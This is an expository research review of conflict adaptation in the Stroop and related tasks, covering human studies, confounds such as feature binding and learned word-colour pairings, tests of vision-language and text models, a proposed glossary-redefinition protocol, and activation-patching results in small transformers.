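Botvinick and colleagues explain this effect with the same loop, since frequent conflict keeps control high. They simulated a Stroop experiment by Joseph Tzelgov and colleagues that varied conflict differently, by diluting equal numbers of congruent and incongruent items with neutral ones so that incongruent items made up 12.5%, 25% or 37.5% of the list. Interference shrank as incongruent items became more common, but facilitation did not change reliably. The simulation gave a similar result.

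For the Stroop simulation, however, λ was 0.95 instead of 0.5. An earlier level of control loses half its influence after one item when λ is 0.5, but after between 13 and 14 items when λ is 0.95. The same equation fits both effects, but in different tasks and with very different rates of decay, so the simulations don't establish that a single process produces both.

The sequence effect may produce some of the proportion-congruency effect without any adjustment to the list as a whole. In a mostly congruent list, most items follow a congruent item, which makes the average congruency effect larger. With the invented figures above, the average effect would be 83 milliseconds (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55) in a list with 80% congruent items and 62 milliseconds in a list with 20%. This difference of 21 milliseconds comes entirely from adjustments between neighbouring items. Moretti, Koch and Schuch (2023)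 raise this problem in *Local and global control adjustments to stimulus-based task conflict in task switching*.

### Control in advance and control on demand

This research repeatedly distinguishes a lasting control setting from a brief adjustment. Braver (2012), in *The variable nature of cognitive control*, calls these proactive and reactive control. Proactive control keeps the goal active in anticipation of conflict, for example by using the pause between Stroop items to prepare to name a colour. Reactive control begins only once conflict has appeared. It takes less preparation and makes sense when conflict is rare or errors do little harm.

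Psychologists usually attribute the proportion-congruency effect to proactive control, but they disagree about the sequence effect. Gratton and colleagues explain it by expectation, which would make it proactive, while many later researchers regard it as a reactive adjustment that lingers from the previous item. Moretti and colleagues cite evidence that the effect fades as the pause between items gets longer, which fits the reactive view, although not every study has found this.

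A design that Larry Jacoby and colleagues developed earlier and popularised in a 2003 paper rules out preparation as an explanation. As *Focusing on conflict in item-specific adaptive control* describes it, half the words appeared mostly in their own colour and the other half mostly in a different colour. The two sets were mixed, and the list as a whole was half congruent, so people could not tell which kind of word was coming. The congruency effect was still larger for the mostly congruent words, so the difference must have arisen after the word appeared. The cause could have been reactive control triggered by that particular word, or something much simpler.

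### Repeated features

Suppose a Stroop task uses only red and blue. If "red" in red ink comes before "red" in blue ink, the word repeats but the colour changes. Under the feature-binding account, people store the word, the colour and the response together as one event. When the word "red" reappears, it brings back the response "red", which competes with the correct response, "blue". Complete repetitions and complete changes don't cause this competition.

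With two colours, these repetitions line up exactly with the four cells:

| Cell | Example sequence | What repeats |
|---|---|---|
| cC | "red" in red, then "red" in red | Everything |
| cC | "red" in red, then "blue" in blue | Nothing |
| cI | "red" in red, then "red" in blue | The word only |
| cI | "red" in red, then "blue" in red | The colour only |
| iC | "red" in blue, then "red" in red | The word only |
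| iC | "red" in blue, then "blue" in blue | The colour only |
| iI | "red" in blue, then "red" in blue | Everything |
| iI | "red" in blue, then "blue" in red | Nothing |

Partial repetitions occur only in cI and iC, the cells where the conflict-monitoring theory predicts slower responses. If control never changes, congruent items take 500 milliseconds, incongruent items take 560, and a partial repetition adds 20, then response times are 500 milliseconds in cC, 580 in cI, 520 in iC and 560 in iI. The formula then gives a sequence effect of 40 milliseconds.

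Mayr, Awh and Laurey (2003) made this objection in *Conflict adaptation effects in the absence of executive control*. They concluded that the level of conflict on the previous item did not cause the effect in their task, and that the existing evidence for conflict adaptation needed to be re-evaluated.

Removing partial repetitions during analysis can't fix a two-colour experiment. Every cI and iC sequence repeats either the word or the colour, so no trials of either type would remain.

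### Words that predict responses

The other main objection concerns how often each word appears in each colour. Schmidt and Besner (2008), in *The Stroop Effect*, give the example of a list in which "blue" is in blue ink 75% of the time and "yellow" is in orange ink 75% of the time. A person might see this sequence:

"yellow" in orange, "blue" in blue, "yellow" in orange, "yellow" in orange, "yellow" in yellow

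By the last item, the word "yellow" has become a cue for the response "orange", so the person is slow to say "yellow" even though the item is congruent. They would have been quick if the ink had been orange again. For the word "blue", the same learning speeds up responses to congruent items.

Learning which response goes with which word can imitate control. If the fixed times are still 500 and 560 milliseconds, but people respond 30 milliseconds faster to each word's usual colour, the congruency effect is 560 − 470, or 90 milliseconds, for "blue", which usually appears in blue. It is 530 − 500, or 30 milliseconds, for "yellow", which usually appears in another colour. The effects differ even though people's ability to ignore the words has not changed. In Lorentz and colleagues' experiment, frequent pairings sped up responses even for neutral words, which have nothing to do with colour.

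Schmidt and Besner reanalysed Jacoby and colleagues' data, ran new experiments, and concluded that the results were entirely consistent with learned pairings but inconsistent with a change in attention to the word. The same explanation works for whole lists, because a mostly congruent list usually consists of words that each appear mostly in their own colour.

Learned word-colour pairings can also affect the sequence effect, and using more colours makes this worse. If a task has four colours and half the items are congruent, each word appears in its own colour 50% of the time and in each of the other three about 17% of the time, so the congruent pairings are the frequent ones. Lee and colleagues explain that people benefit more from a frequent pairing right after another frequent pairing, so the congruency effect grows after congruent items without any change in control. Showing every word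 equally often in every colour would remove the pairings, but only a quarter of the items would then be congruent.

### Designs that separate the explanations

In 2019, Senne Braem, Julie Bugg and colleagues published *Measuring Adaptive Control in Conflict Tasks*, a set of joint recommendations from researchers on opposing sides, including Schmidt. Their recommendations for the sequence effect avoid both problems by splitting a larger set of stimuli into smaller ones. With four colours, the experimenter makes one pair from red and blue and another from yellow and green. Each word appears only in the two colours of its pair, equally often in each, and the pairs take turns:

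| Position | Item | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "red" in blue | |
| 2 | "green" in green | iC |
| 3 | "blue" in blue | cC |
| 4 | "yellow" in green | cI |
| 5 | "red" in blue | iI |

Consecutive items never share a word, colour or response. Half the items are congruent, and no word is paired more often with one response than another. An item can still share a feature with the item two places before it, but when the order is random this is equally likely for all four combinations of previous and current congruency.

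The pairs also need separate responses. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, Kim and Cho combined two Simon tasks, one answered with the index and middle fingers and the other with the ring and little fingers.

To measure the proportion-congruency effect, the recommended design uses separate items for creating the adaptation and for measuring it. *A spatial version of the Stroop task* calls these inducer and diagnostic items. Here is an invented example with 200 items per list:

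| | Mostly congruent list | Mostly incongruent list |
|---|---|---|
| 150 inducer items (red and blue) | 90% congruent | 10% congruent |
| 50 diagnostic items (yellow and green) | 50% congruent | 50% congruent |
| Whole list | 80% congruent | 20% congruent |

The inducer items set how common conflict is in each list, and only the diagnostic items are scored. The diagnostic items have the same pairings in both lists, so learning the pairings can't explain a difference between the lists. If people show a smaller congruency effect for the diagnostic items, yellow and green, in the mostly incongruent list, they must have transferred something from the inducer items.

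This design makes the score less precise, because three-quarters of the responses don't count towards it. Each list in the example has only 25 congruent and 25 incongruent diagnostic items. The design also does not remove the influence of the immediately preceding item, because diagnostic items in the mostly congruent list usually follow a congruent one. Comparing the lists separately for items with a congruent and an incongruent predecessor controls for this, but leaves fewer items in each comparison.

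### Evidence from the stricter designs

The sequence effect still appears under these controls. *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0* (Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues, 2014) found it in colour-word Stroop, picture-word Stroop and flanker tasks, all designed to prevent both feature binding and learned pairings.

The meta-analysis by Lee and colleagues covers 311 experiments from 146 studies published between 1992 and 2023. It includes only experiments in which young, healthy adults responded by pressing keys and the lists had equal numbers of congruent and incongruent items. Effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, which here divides the average effect by its standard deviation across people.

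| Experiments | Number | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature repetitions included | 55 | 1.28 | 1.09 to 1.48 |
| Repetitions and learned pairings both controlled | 99 | 0.95 | 0.82 to 1.07 |
| Two tasks mixed, previous item from the same task | 11 | 1.54 | 0.95 to 2.13 |
| Two tasks mixed, previous item from the other task | 19 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |

The confounds account for some of the effect but apparently not most of it. If individual scores followed a bell curve, a *g* of 0.95 would mean that about five people in six had a positive score. But *g* does not give the effect in milliseconds, which can differ a great deal between two experiments with the same *g*.

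The true average may be lower. One test found strong signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, although a second method found none missing. But Lee and colleagues counted 28 non-significant results without a reported statistic as zero, which would make their estimate too low.

The last two rows of the table show that the adjustment is largely specific to a task. Conflict in a flanker item does little to help with a Simon item right after it. Moretti and colleagues found something similar when people switched between two tasks. People responded more slowly when a stimulus suited both tasks, even though both called for the same key. This delay was shorter after another such stimulus, but only if the task stayed the same. The pattern fits a change in attention to particular features better than a general increase in effort.

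The meta-analysis found no correlation between the size of the congruency effect and the size of the sequence effect across experiments (*r* = −0.08). An experimenter therefore can't infer from the size of the congruency effect whether adaptation occurred. Because the correlation compares experiments rather than people, it also can't show whether easily distracted people adapt more.

A sequence effect without repetitions or learned pairings is good evidence that something about the previous item's congruency carries over, but it does not show that people respond to conflict itself. The same controls do not rule out expectation, the explanation Gratton and colleagues proposed, or a broader version of feature binding. In that version, people store an item's congruency along with its other features, and a second incongruent item helps them retrieve how they handled the first. Schmidt (2023)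 remains critical of the conflict-monitoring theory in *Is conflict adaptation adaptive?* and argues that it faces ecological problems.

Treittinger and colleagues provide recent evidence on adaptation to whole lists, following up a 2013 finding that people adapt quickly when a mostly congruent list gives way to a mostly incongruent one, but show little or no change in the other direction. One explanation is that people who are concentrating on the colour fail to notice that the words have become helpful. Another is that people get better at incongruent items with practice, which adds to the expected drop in the congruency effect when the list becomes mostly incongruent and cancels the expected rise when it becomes mostly congruent.

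In their first experiment, 50 people made both transitions in two sessions on different days, with 200 items in each list. In this and two further colour-word experiments, practice could exaggerate or hide the asymmetry, depending on which transition came first. The fourth experiment used faces and names, and introduced new ones for the second transition to limit practice. The asymmetry then appeared in either order, and also appeared for items that were 50% congruent in every list.

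This supports the idea that people adjust to the list as a whole, because learned pairings can't explain a change in those items. The result fits less well with the simplest form of the conflict-monitoring loop. Its equation uses the same λ whether control is rising or falling, which doesn't obviously explain why people tighten control more readily than they relax it.

A list effect also doesn't necessarily mean that people hold one setting throughout the list. In *Task-control adaptation in task switching* (2025), Moretti and Koch asked how people adapt when stimuli that suit two tasks are common. Constantly ignoring one feature would not work, because the irrelevant feature becomes relevant when the task changes. Their results suggested that people adjusted briefly after each stimulus appeared. In a Stroop task, where the word is always irrelevant, a lasting setting is more plausible, but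 the proportion-congruency effect alone can't establish it.

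## Testing language models for conflict adaptation

Only one published experiment seems to have tested language models for a congruency sequence effect. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 open models images of two coloured words. Twelve of the models did better on an incongruent second word when the first word was also incongruent. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a follow-up or a test for the proportion-congruency effect. Hu's result looks like conflict adaptation, but models could produce the same scores just by inferring which task they had been given.

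### Two words in one image

The words appeared side by side or one above the other, in six colours: red, blue, green, yellow, pink and brown. The instructions told the model to name the two ink colours in order, in exactly two words, and not to read what the words said. The two words in an image never had a colour in common, either in meaning or in ink. This determines the number of possible sequences for each arrangement:

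| Cell | Example | Calculation | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| cC | "red" in red, "blue" in blue | 6 × 5 | 30 |
| cI | "red" in red, "blue" in green | 6 × 5 × 4 | 120 |
| iC | "red" in blue, "green" in green | 6 × 5 × 4 | 120 |
| iI | "red" in blue, "green" in yellow | 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 | 360 |

Hu measured the log-probability of the correct second colour. It was higher in iI than in cI in 12 models, and the arrangement of the words made no meaningful difference.

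The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, showed the opposite pattern. It answered every item correctly, so Hu suspects a ceiling effect. The workshop abstract of *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* calls this only a possibility. The 32-billion-parameter model from the same series also had perfect accuracy but showed the usual pattern. A ceiling would explain a very small difference better than a reversed one, although when every log-probability is close to zero, a trivial influence could reverse the difference.

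The 13 models aren't independent. They come from four families, and these overlap because the language component of InternVL 3.5 4B is a Qwen model. A result of 12 out of 13 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with independent models, where it would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

### How the design compares with human experiments

The design deals well with the two main confounds in human research. The words share no colours, so the second item never partly repeats the first. Each image also came with its own instructions, so a model had no earlier images from which to learn how words and inks are usually paired.

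The comparison of cI with iI is weaker evidence of conflict adaptation, because the sequence effect depends on all four cells. Hu plots all four but discusses only cI and iI. A model might do better on both congruent and incongruent second words after an incongruent first word, which would not be conflict adaptation.

The design could cause a small general improvement of this kind. After a congruent first word, five colours remain for the second word, but only four remain after an incongruent one. A model that guessed among colours it had not yet seen would be right 20% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second, a difference of 0.22 in log-probability. This advantage would apply equally to iC and iI, so the full formula would remove it.

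One model, InternVL 3.5 4B, very probably shows the full effect, based on its published error rates. It made errors on 17.5% of cI sequences and 2.5% of iI sequences, an improvement of 15 percentage points. For the sequence effect in accuracy to be zero, accuracy on congruent second words would also have to rise by 15 points after an incongruent first word, so accuracy in cC could be no higher than 85%. That is unlikely, because reading the word and naming the ink both give the right answer in cC.

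A bigger difference from human experiments is that the model receives both words in one image before it writes anything, whereas a person responds to one item before the next appears. The second word could therefore affect the first answer as easily as the first word affects the second answer. Comparing the log-probability of the first answer in iC and iI would test this without any new images. If the first answer is also better when the second word is incongruent, the cause is probably something about the image as a whole, since a model can't adapt to an item it has not yet reached.

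Only the answers are produced one after another. When the model names the second colour, the text it is continuing already includes its first answer.

### Inferring the task from the first answer

If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both "name the ink" and "read the word". If the first word is "red" in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only "name the ink". An incongruent first item therefore gives the model evidence about its task that a congruent one does not, and the model could use this evidence without exerting more control.

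InternVL's error rates show how this could work. Suppose the instructions leave the model with an 82.5% chance of naming the second ink and a 17.5% chance of reading the second word, or odds of 4.7 to 1. If the first word is congruent, its answer leaves the odds unchanged, so the model gets 17.5% of incongruent second words wrong. If the first word is incongruent and the answer "blue" is 8.3 times as likely under ink naming as under reading, the odds rise to 39 to 1 and the error rate falls to 2.5%. Accuracy on congruent second words doesn't change, because both tasks give the same answer. The result is a full congruency sequence effect, although the model is no better at ignoring words. The factor of 8.3 was chosen to match the data, so the match is not evidence for this explanation, but it does show that even the complete four-cell result could not rule the explanation out.

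Language models can infer tasks in this way, at least from examples an experimenter supplies. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one set, every positive review was about a film and every negative one about a restaurant, so the labels could stand for either opinion or topic. It then tested the models on items where the two rules disagreed.

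Adding an instruction that stated the intended rule hardly helped the original GPT-3. The share of answers that followed the rule rose by 1.6 percentage points when the rule was the dataset's usual one and fell by 2.4 points when it was the alternative. Including examples that fitted only the intended rule raised the share by 12.9 and 18.6 points, respectively. In an instruction-tuned version, instructions and such examples both helped substantially.

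*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", where the correct label might depend on the animal or on the outdoor location. Given up to 20 examples, each followed by its correct label, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 identified the rule better than people did. Every model still did worse than an ideal reasoner, which would stop making errors once the examples ruled out one of the rules.

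These models are old, and the studies don't show that Hu's models did the same thing. Hu's instructions were also explicit, which should have left little to infer. But explicit instructions are not always enough for a model. Teker and colleagues found that interference in one model persisted across prompt wordings, though its size depended on how specific they were. InternVL still got more than a sixth of the cI sequences wrong. Hu, whose earlier work with Lewis showed models doing the wrong n-back task, raises a similar concern and acknowledges that conflict may help a model understand what the task requires.

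People may face a version of the same problem. *Facilitating Goal-Oriented Behaviour in the Stroop Task* describes Michael Kane and Randall Engle's proposal that people sometimes lose track of the goal and read the word, and don't notice on congruent items because the answer is still right. An incongruent item might then remind them of the goal. Unlike these people, who understood the goal before losing track of it, a model may never have settled on one task.

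A neutral first word would help separate the explanations. If the first word is "table" in red ink, the answer "red" is correct only if the task is to name the ink, but the word names no rival colour to cause conflict. "Table" should help with the next item about as much as an incongruent word does if the model is inferring its task, but much less if control rises in response to conflict between answers.

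### Why a model that is reset between items cannot adapt

Ordinary use does not change a language model's weights, so anything that carries over from one item to the next must be in the text the model is processing or in stored calculations from that text. If each item has its own conversation, the model's probabilities depend only on that item and its instructions, so the order of the items can't affect them.

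Separate conversations are the right choice for measuring average interference. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), for instance, ran every trial in an independent session so that one trial could not contaminate another. This precaution also rules out conflict adaptation, because the model has no earlier trials to adapt to. The absence of a sequence effect under these conditions therefore doesn't show that a model failed to adapt.

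Results averaged by condition also can't show adaptation. *CogBattery* presented Stroop items in the order human participants had seen them, but it reports only average accuracy on congruent and incongruent items. Researchers could calculate a sequence effect from the planned release of model replies, but the effect would be meaningful only for models that still had the previous item in their context.

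Separate conversations are a useful negative control. If a sequence effect appears across them, something is wrong with the experiment. For example, a chatbot's memory feature may be passing information from one conversation to the next.

### A protocol for text models

The redefinition items from *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* suit a text version of the conflict adaptation test because they need no images and because the log-probability margin can detect interference even in models that make few errors.

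Each conversation starts with the instruction to give a word related to the term in each glossary entry, using the meaning in the entry. The model then receives one earlier item, with its answer already written, followed by a measuring item. The earlier item can be one of three kinds:

| Earlier item | Correct answer | Conflict with the usual meaning | What the answer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Apple" means "fruit" (congruent) | "Fruit" | None | Usual meaning and glossary |
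| "Apple" means "river" (incongruent) | "River" | Strong | Glossary only |
| "Ladder" means "river" (neutral) | "River" | Little | Glossary only |

The measuring item defines "doctor" as "hospital" in the congruent version and as "forest" in the incongruent one. Its score is the log-probability of the word given in the definition minus that of the other word. The congruency effect is the congruent score minus the incongruent score. A general preference for "hospital" increases this effect by the same amount after every kind of earlier item, so the increase cancels when the experimenter compares the effect across these kinds.

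The next table shows what the two explanations predict. "Benefit" is how much smaller the congruency effect is after an incongruent item than after a congruent one.

| Condition | If conflict raises control | If the model infers its task |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for the measuring item | No benefit | No benefit |
| Shared context, correct answer kept | Benefit | Benefit |
| Neutral earlier item | Little improvement over a congruent one | About as helpful as an incongruent one |
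| Earlier answer masked with dots | Benefit remains | Benefit shrinks or disappears |
| "River" replaced with "fruit" | Benefit remains | Benefit reverses |
| Feedback says only "Correct" | Benefit about the same | Benefit may grow |
| Feedback adds that the glossary meaning was required | Benefit remains | Benefit shrinks or disappears |

The first two rows show whether there is any effect to explain, but they can't distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter who finds no benefit with shared context and correct answers has little reason to run the full set of conditions.

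#### Masked and replaced answers

Conflict can still arise when someone else writes the model's earlier answer, because a transformer calculates a prediction at every point in the text, including the point just before that answer. If "fruit" and "river" compete there, any signal of that competition is available later in the conversation, even when dots replace the answer. The conflict explanation therefore predicts a benefit with masked answers.

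A benefit that remained after masking would not prove the conflict explanation, because the entry "apple means river" may clarify what the instruction is about even without an answer. This possibility is similar to Hu's concern about task comprehension, and it is why the test replaces answers as well as masking them.

Replacing "river" with "fruit" tests the two explanations against each other. The item contains the same conflict, but its answer is now evidence that the conversation uses ordinary meanings. If interference still fell, that would strongly support the conflict explanation. If interference rose, task inference would be the better explanation, but its effect could be masking a smaller adjustment of control.

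Earlier results give good reason to expect interference to rise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and set the proportion of earlier totals that were wrong. Each new total was scored relative to the previous one, so an old error did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as that proportion rose, including in models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this decline, and their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The protocol should therefore begin with reasoning off, since a model that handles each turn independently may not show any sequence effect.

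A single altered answer can affect later ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the researchers added 10 to one value that a model had written while keeping a count. The error persisted in all 20 runs without a reminder, while the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs with an exact reminder. Because each count depends on the one before, this persistence is less surprising than a wrong glossary answer affecting an unrelated word.

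When researchers replace an answer, they should keep the new one in the assistant's turn, because who appears to have made a mistake could matter as well as the mistake itself. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) cites separate studies that varied a mistake's apparent author and its message role. The answer in that turn also must not be one of the possible answers to the measuring item. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models often repeated wrong answers from earlier in a conversation, even when the researchers had picked those answers at random, and became more confident after seeing them.

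#### Feedback

Feedback that says only "Correct" confirms that the glossary meaning was right after an incongruent item, but it doesn't help identify the task after a congruent item, where the answer fits both tasks. Task inference therefore predicts that a preceding incongruent item will help more with this feedback than without it, unless the model could already identify its task with near certainty.

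Feedback that explains why an answer was correct lets congruent items reveal the task. If the user replies "Correct, the glossary meaning was required" after the answer "fruit", the model no longer needs an incongruent item to identify the task. Task inference predicts that such feedback will shrink the benefit of a preceding incongruent item, while the conflict explanation gives no obvious reason to expect a change.

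The sentence about the glossary might also help just because it repeats the instruction, whether or not it refers to an earlier answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* identifies the same problem in its experiment, where a prompt for self-correction always followed the model's first response. The remedy is to also give the follow-up instruction in a new conversation, which here means putting the sentence before the measuring item with no earlier item.

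### Varying the proportion of conflict

A test for the proportion-congruency effect needs a longer list. As in the human designs, one set of items creates the adaptation and a separate set measures it. *Effects of conflict trial proportion* made 16.7% or 83.3% of the items congruent in one task and 50% in a second task. A list of 24 glossary items can use the same proportions, with either 4 congruent and 20 incongruent items or the reverse. The items that measure the adaptation should use different words, and half of them should be congruent.

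Repeated measurement is easier with language models than with people. The experimenter can save the 24 items with their answers, add one measuring item, record the score, and then return to the saved list and add a different one. Every measuring item therefore follows exactly the same history, and none affects another. Both lists should end with the same congruent item, so that a difference in their scores can't come from the item just before the measurement.

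The earlier answers in both lists should be prewritten and correct. If the model wrote its own answers, it would probably make more errors in the mostly incongruent list. Those errors could then cause further errors, as Sinha and colleagues found, and hide any adaptation.

If the conflict explanation is right, the congruency effect should be smaller in the mostly incongruent list. An ideal reasoner would show almost no difference between the lists, because even four incongruent items give strong evidence about the task. If each answer is independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 8.3, as in the InternVL example, four items would multiply them by more than 4,000.

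Real models are not ideal reasoners, so a difference between the two lists would not rule out task inference. Also testing lists with 0, 1 and 2 incongruent items would be more informative. If models infer the task, the first incongruent item should help most and later ones progressively less. Masking all the answers would also be useful. As with a single item, the difference between lists should remain if conflict raises control, and shrink if the answers reveal the task.

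The experimenter can also vary the order of the same 24 items, placing most of the conflict in either the first or the second half of the list. In the conflict-monitoring loop, control relaxes during a run of congruent items, so interference should be greater when most of the conflict came early. An ideal reasoner learns nothing about the task from congruent items and keeps what it learned from incongruent ones, so order should make no difference. An order effect would be ambiguous, however, because a model may simply give more weight to recent text. The human evidence is not clear-cut either, since Treittinger and colleagues found that people tighten control more readily than they relax it.

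Before running any of these lists, the experimenter should check whether a simple rule could solve them. In an earlier version of one control task in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, a model could get all 800 items right without the intended deduction by answering "true" whenever the queried word had appeared. The glossary items have a similar shortcut. The correct answer is always the last word of the definition, so a model might learn from the earlier turns to copy that word without using its meaning. A second version could offer two options that are not in the definition, such as "tree" and "nurse" when "doctor" means "forest". Copying would then fail, and the usual meaning of "doctor" would still favour "nurse".

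## Finding the source of interference inside the model

A model might show less interference after conflict because control strengthened the instructed answer or because it weakened the habitual one. Either change would raise the log-probability margin, so we could not tell from the model's answers which had occurred.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For one-token answers, the margin is the difference between the two answers' logits. Suppose "forest" has a logit of 6 and "hospital" has a logit of 5. Raising "forest" to 8 or lowering "hospital" to 3 would widen the margin from 1 to 3. If these were the only possible answers, "forest" would have a probability of 95% either way.

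Researchers who have a model's weights can look at the calculations that produce its logits. They can also alter part of a calculation and see whether the interference changes, which is much harder to do in people.

### Stronger targets or weaker distractions in people

Psychologists have the same problem, because response times usually fit explanations with and without suppression equally well. In 2005, Tobias Egner and Joy Hirsch tried to distinguish them with brain scans. Their participants saw the names of actors and politicians printed over famous faces, and categorised the face in some blocks and the name in others. When the face was the target, a brain area that responds to faces was more active on incongruent items that followed another incongruent item. The area showed no matching drop when the face was the distraction. Egner and Hirsch concluded that control works mainly by strengthening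 the target.

In *Adaptation to recent conflict in the classical color-word Stroop-task mainly involves facilitation*, Purmann and Pollmann (2015) point out that a face and a name are separate stimuli, whereas a Stroop word and its ink are one, and that switching tasks between blocks may have affected the results. They repeated the test with colour words and 18 students, and never repeated a colour from one item to the next. The congruency effect fell from 128 milliseconds after congruent items to 98 after incongruent ones. On incongruent items, colour areas of the brain were more active if the previous item had also been incongruent, while activity in a word area did not depend on the previous item.

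This supports Egner and Hirsch, but colour areas were just as active when two congruent items came in a row, which simple strengthening does not predict. With only 18 people, the study could also easily have missed a small drop in activity in the word area.

Faces may also be a poor choice of distraction. In *Famous Faces Demand Attention Due to Reduced Inhibitory Processing*, Machado, Guiney and Mitchell (2011) showed people a distracting picture up to 950 milliseconds before a target. After the longest delay, people responded more slowly to a target that matched the distraction, a sign that they had suppressed it. This happened with objects and upside-down faces but not with upright famous faces. Egner and Hirsch may therefore have found no suppression because famous faces are hard to suppress, although the difference between upright and upside-down faces was statistically reliable only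 in the error rates.

Other experiments have found suppression. *Attention enhances the neural processing of relevant features and suppresses the processing* (2008) reported that colour areas were more active and word areas less active during a Stroop task than during neutral colour naming. Because the study compared whole tasks, the suppression may reflect a lasting setting rather than an adjustment after each conflict. In one experiment by Ritz and colleagues, participants mainly weakened the distraction after conflict but mainly strengthened the target when they could earn a reward. People can evidently do both, so there is no single human pattern to look for in a model.

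### Copying activity from the control prompt

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. For each token it holds a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates using information from that token and the ones before it. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt, save some of its activations, and copy them into the same place while the model processes a second prompt. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the answer changes, the copied activations must contain something that affects it.

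*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* applied this method to its matched prompts. One conflict prompt defines "small" as "big", and the habitual answer is "tiny". Its control prompt replaces "small" with a neutral word. The experiment copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at up to three positions: the word being defined ("small"), its new meaning ("big"), and the word in the question ("small" again).

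The result is a recovery score:

Recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) ÷ (control margin − conflict margin)

If the margin is 6 in the control prompt, 2 in the conflict prompt and 5 after patching, recovery is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patch removed all the interference, and a negative score means the patch increased it.

| Model | Layer | Both uses of "small" | All three positions | All three, but "big" replaced from another item |
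|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 15 | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 3 | 0.68 | 1.04 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 0.87 | 1.06 | −1.14 |

Patching all three positions removed nearly all the interference, with recovery between 0.92 and 1.06. The highest recovery from patching a single position was 0.35. Patching only the defined word in the instruction-tuned Gemma gave −3.33, probably because the definition and the question then seem to be about different words.

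Full recovery is less impressive than it sounds, however, because the two prompts differ only in the word "small" and its replacement. Copying the activations for both uses of "small" before the first layer would amount to swapping the words, and recovery would be exactly 1. The results for three of the five models come from layer 2 or 3, which is close to the input. The results for the other two come from about halfway through the network and are more informative.

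The need for the third position also depends on the layer. By the middle layers, the activations for "big" have presumably absorbed information from the "small" before it, and patching "small" alone can't undo that. The paper compared all the patches at the layer selected for the three-position patch, which gave that patch an advantage. When the paper chose the layer using some items and tested on others, the three-position patch still beat the best two-position patch by 0.11 to 0.39 on average. But when each patch was tested at its own best layer, patching both uses of "small" near the input also worked well.

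### Lowering the habitual answer is not enough

The last column of the table shows the results of a further test, which kept the two correct patches for "small" but took the activations for the new meaning from another item's control prompt, for example one that defines a word as "cold". Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and average recovery was negative in every model.

Looking at each logit separately shows what went wrong. This table gives the change in each logit, in nats, relative to the conflict prompt without a patch.

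| Model | Habitual answer: correct patch | Habitual answer: swapped patch | Instructed answer: correct patch | Instructed answer: swapped patch | Margin: correct patch | Margin: swapped patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −3.13 | −5.34 | −1.39 | −12.79 | +1.74 | −7.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −11.05 | −13.70 | −6.97 | −16.48 | +4.08 | −2.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −3.72 | −6.02 | +0.17 | −8.04 | +3.89 | −2.03 |
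| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | −5.60 | −8.03 | −1.78 | −16.92 | +3.83 | −8.89 |
| OLMo-1B | −3.41 | −5.50 | −1.38 | −7.68 | +2.03 | −2.19 |

In the base Gemma model, the correct patch lowered the habitual answer by 3.72 nats and hardly changed the instructed one. The swapped patch lowered the habitual answer by 6.02 nats but lowered the instructed answer by 8.04, so the margin shrank. The same thing happened in the other four models. The swapped patch would have seemed more successful than the correct one if only the habitual answer had been measured.

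The correct patch widened the margin mainly by lowering the score of "tiny", not by raising the score of "big". This suggests that the familiar word interferes by making its usual associate more likely. The score of "big" also fell in four of the five models, which fits the earlier suggestion that "small" normally raises the scores of both words.

A drop in one answer's logit does not necessarily make that answer less likely, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the correct patch had lowered every word's logit by about 3.7 nats in the base Gemma model, it would have strengthened "big" and left "tiny" unchanged relative to other words. Comparing both answers with the average logit of unrelated words would show whether this happened. A uniform shift would not affect the margins.

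The patch also removes the influence of a familiar word rather than increasing control, so it provides more evidence about where interference comes from than about how a model overcomes it.

The swapped patch has its own weakness, which the paper acknowledges. The other item usually has a different instructed answer, so its activations probably carry the identity of a different word. Inserting them would in effect tell the model that "small" means "cold", which would make "big" less likely. The test therefore doesn't show that the activations for "big" hold a link between "big" and the word it defines. A fairer test would take the replacement activations from a prompt that defines some other word as "big".

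The experiment covers only antonyms, in only one of the paper's four prompt formats. It used only items that already showed interference in the model being tested, 32 per model except for the instruction-tuned Gemma, which had 14. Since prior strength did not predict interference for antonyms, the patching results can't explain why it did for the other kinds of redefinition. All five models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

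### Switching features off

Patching requires a second prompt to copy from. Ablation instead switches off part of a model to see what stops working. Choosing the part is difficult because a single activation often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train another network to re-express a layer's calculation as many features, only a few of which should be active at once. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable pattern, such as the colour red. Feature ablation sets selected features to zero while the model runs.

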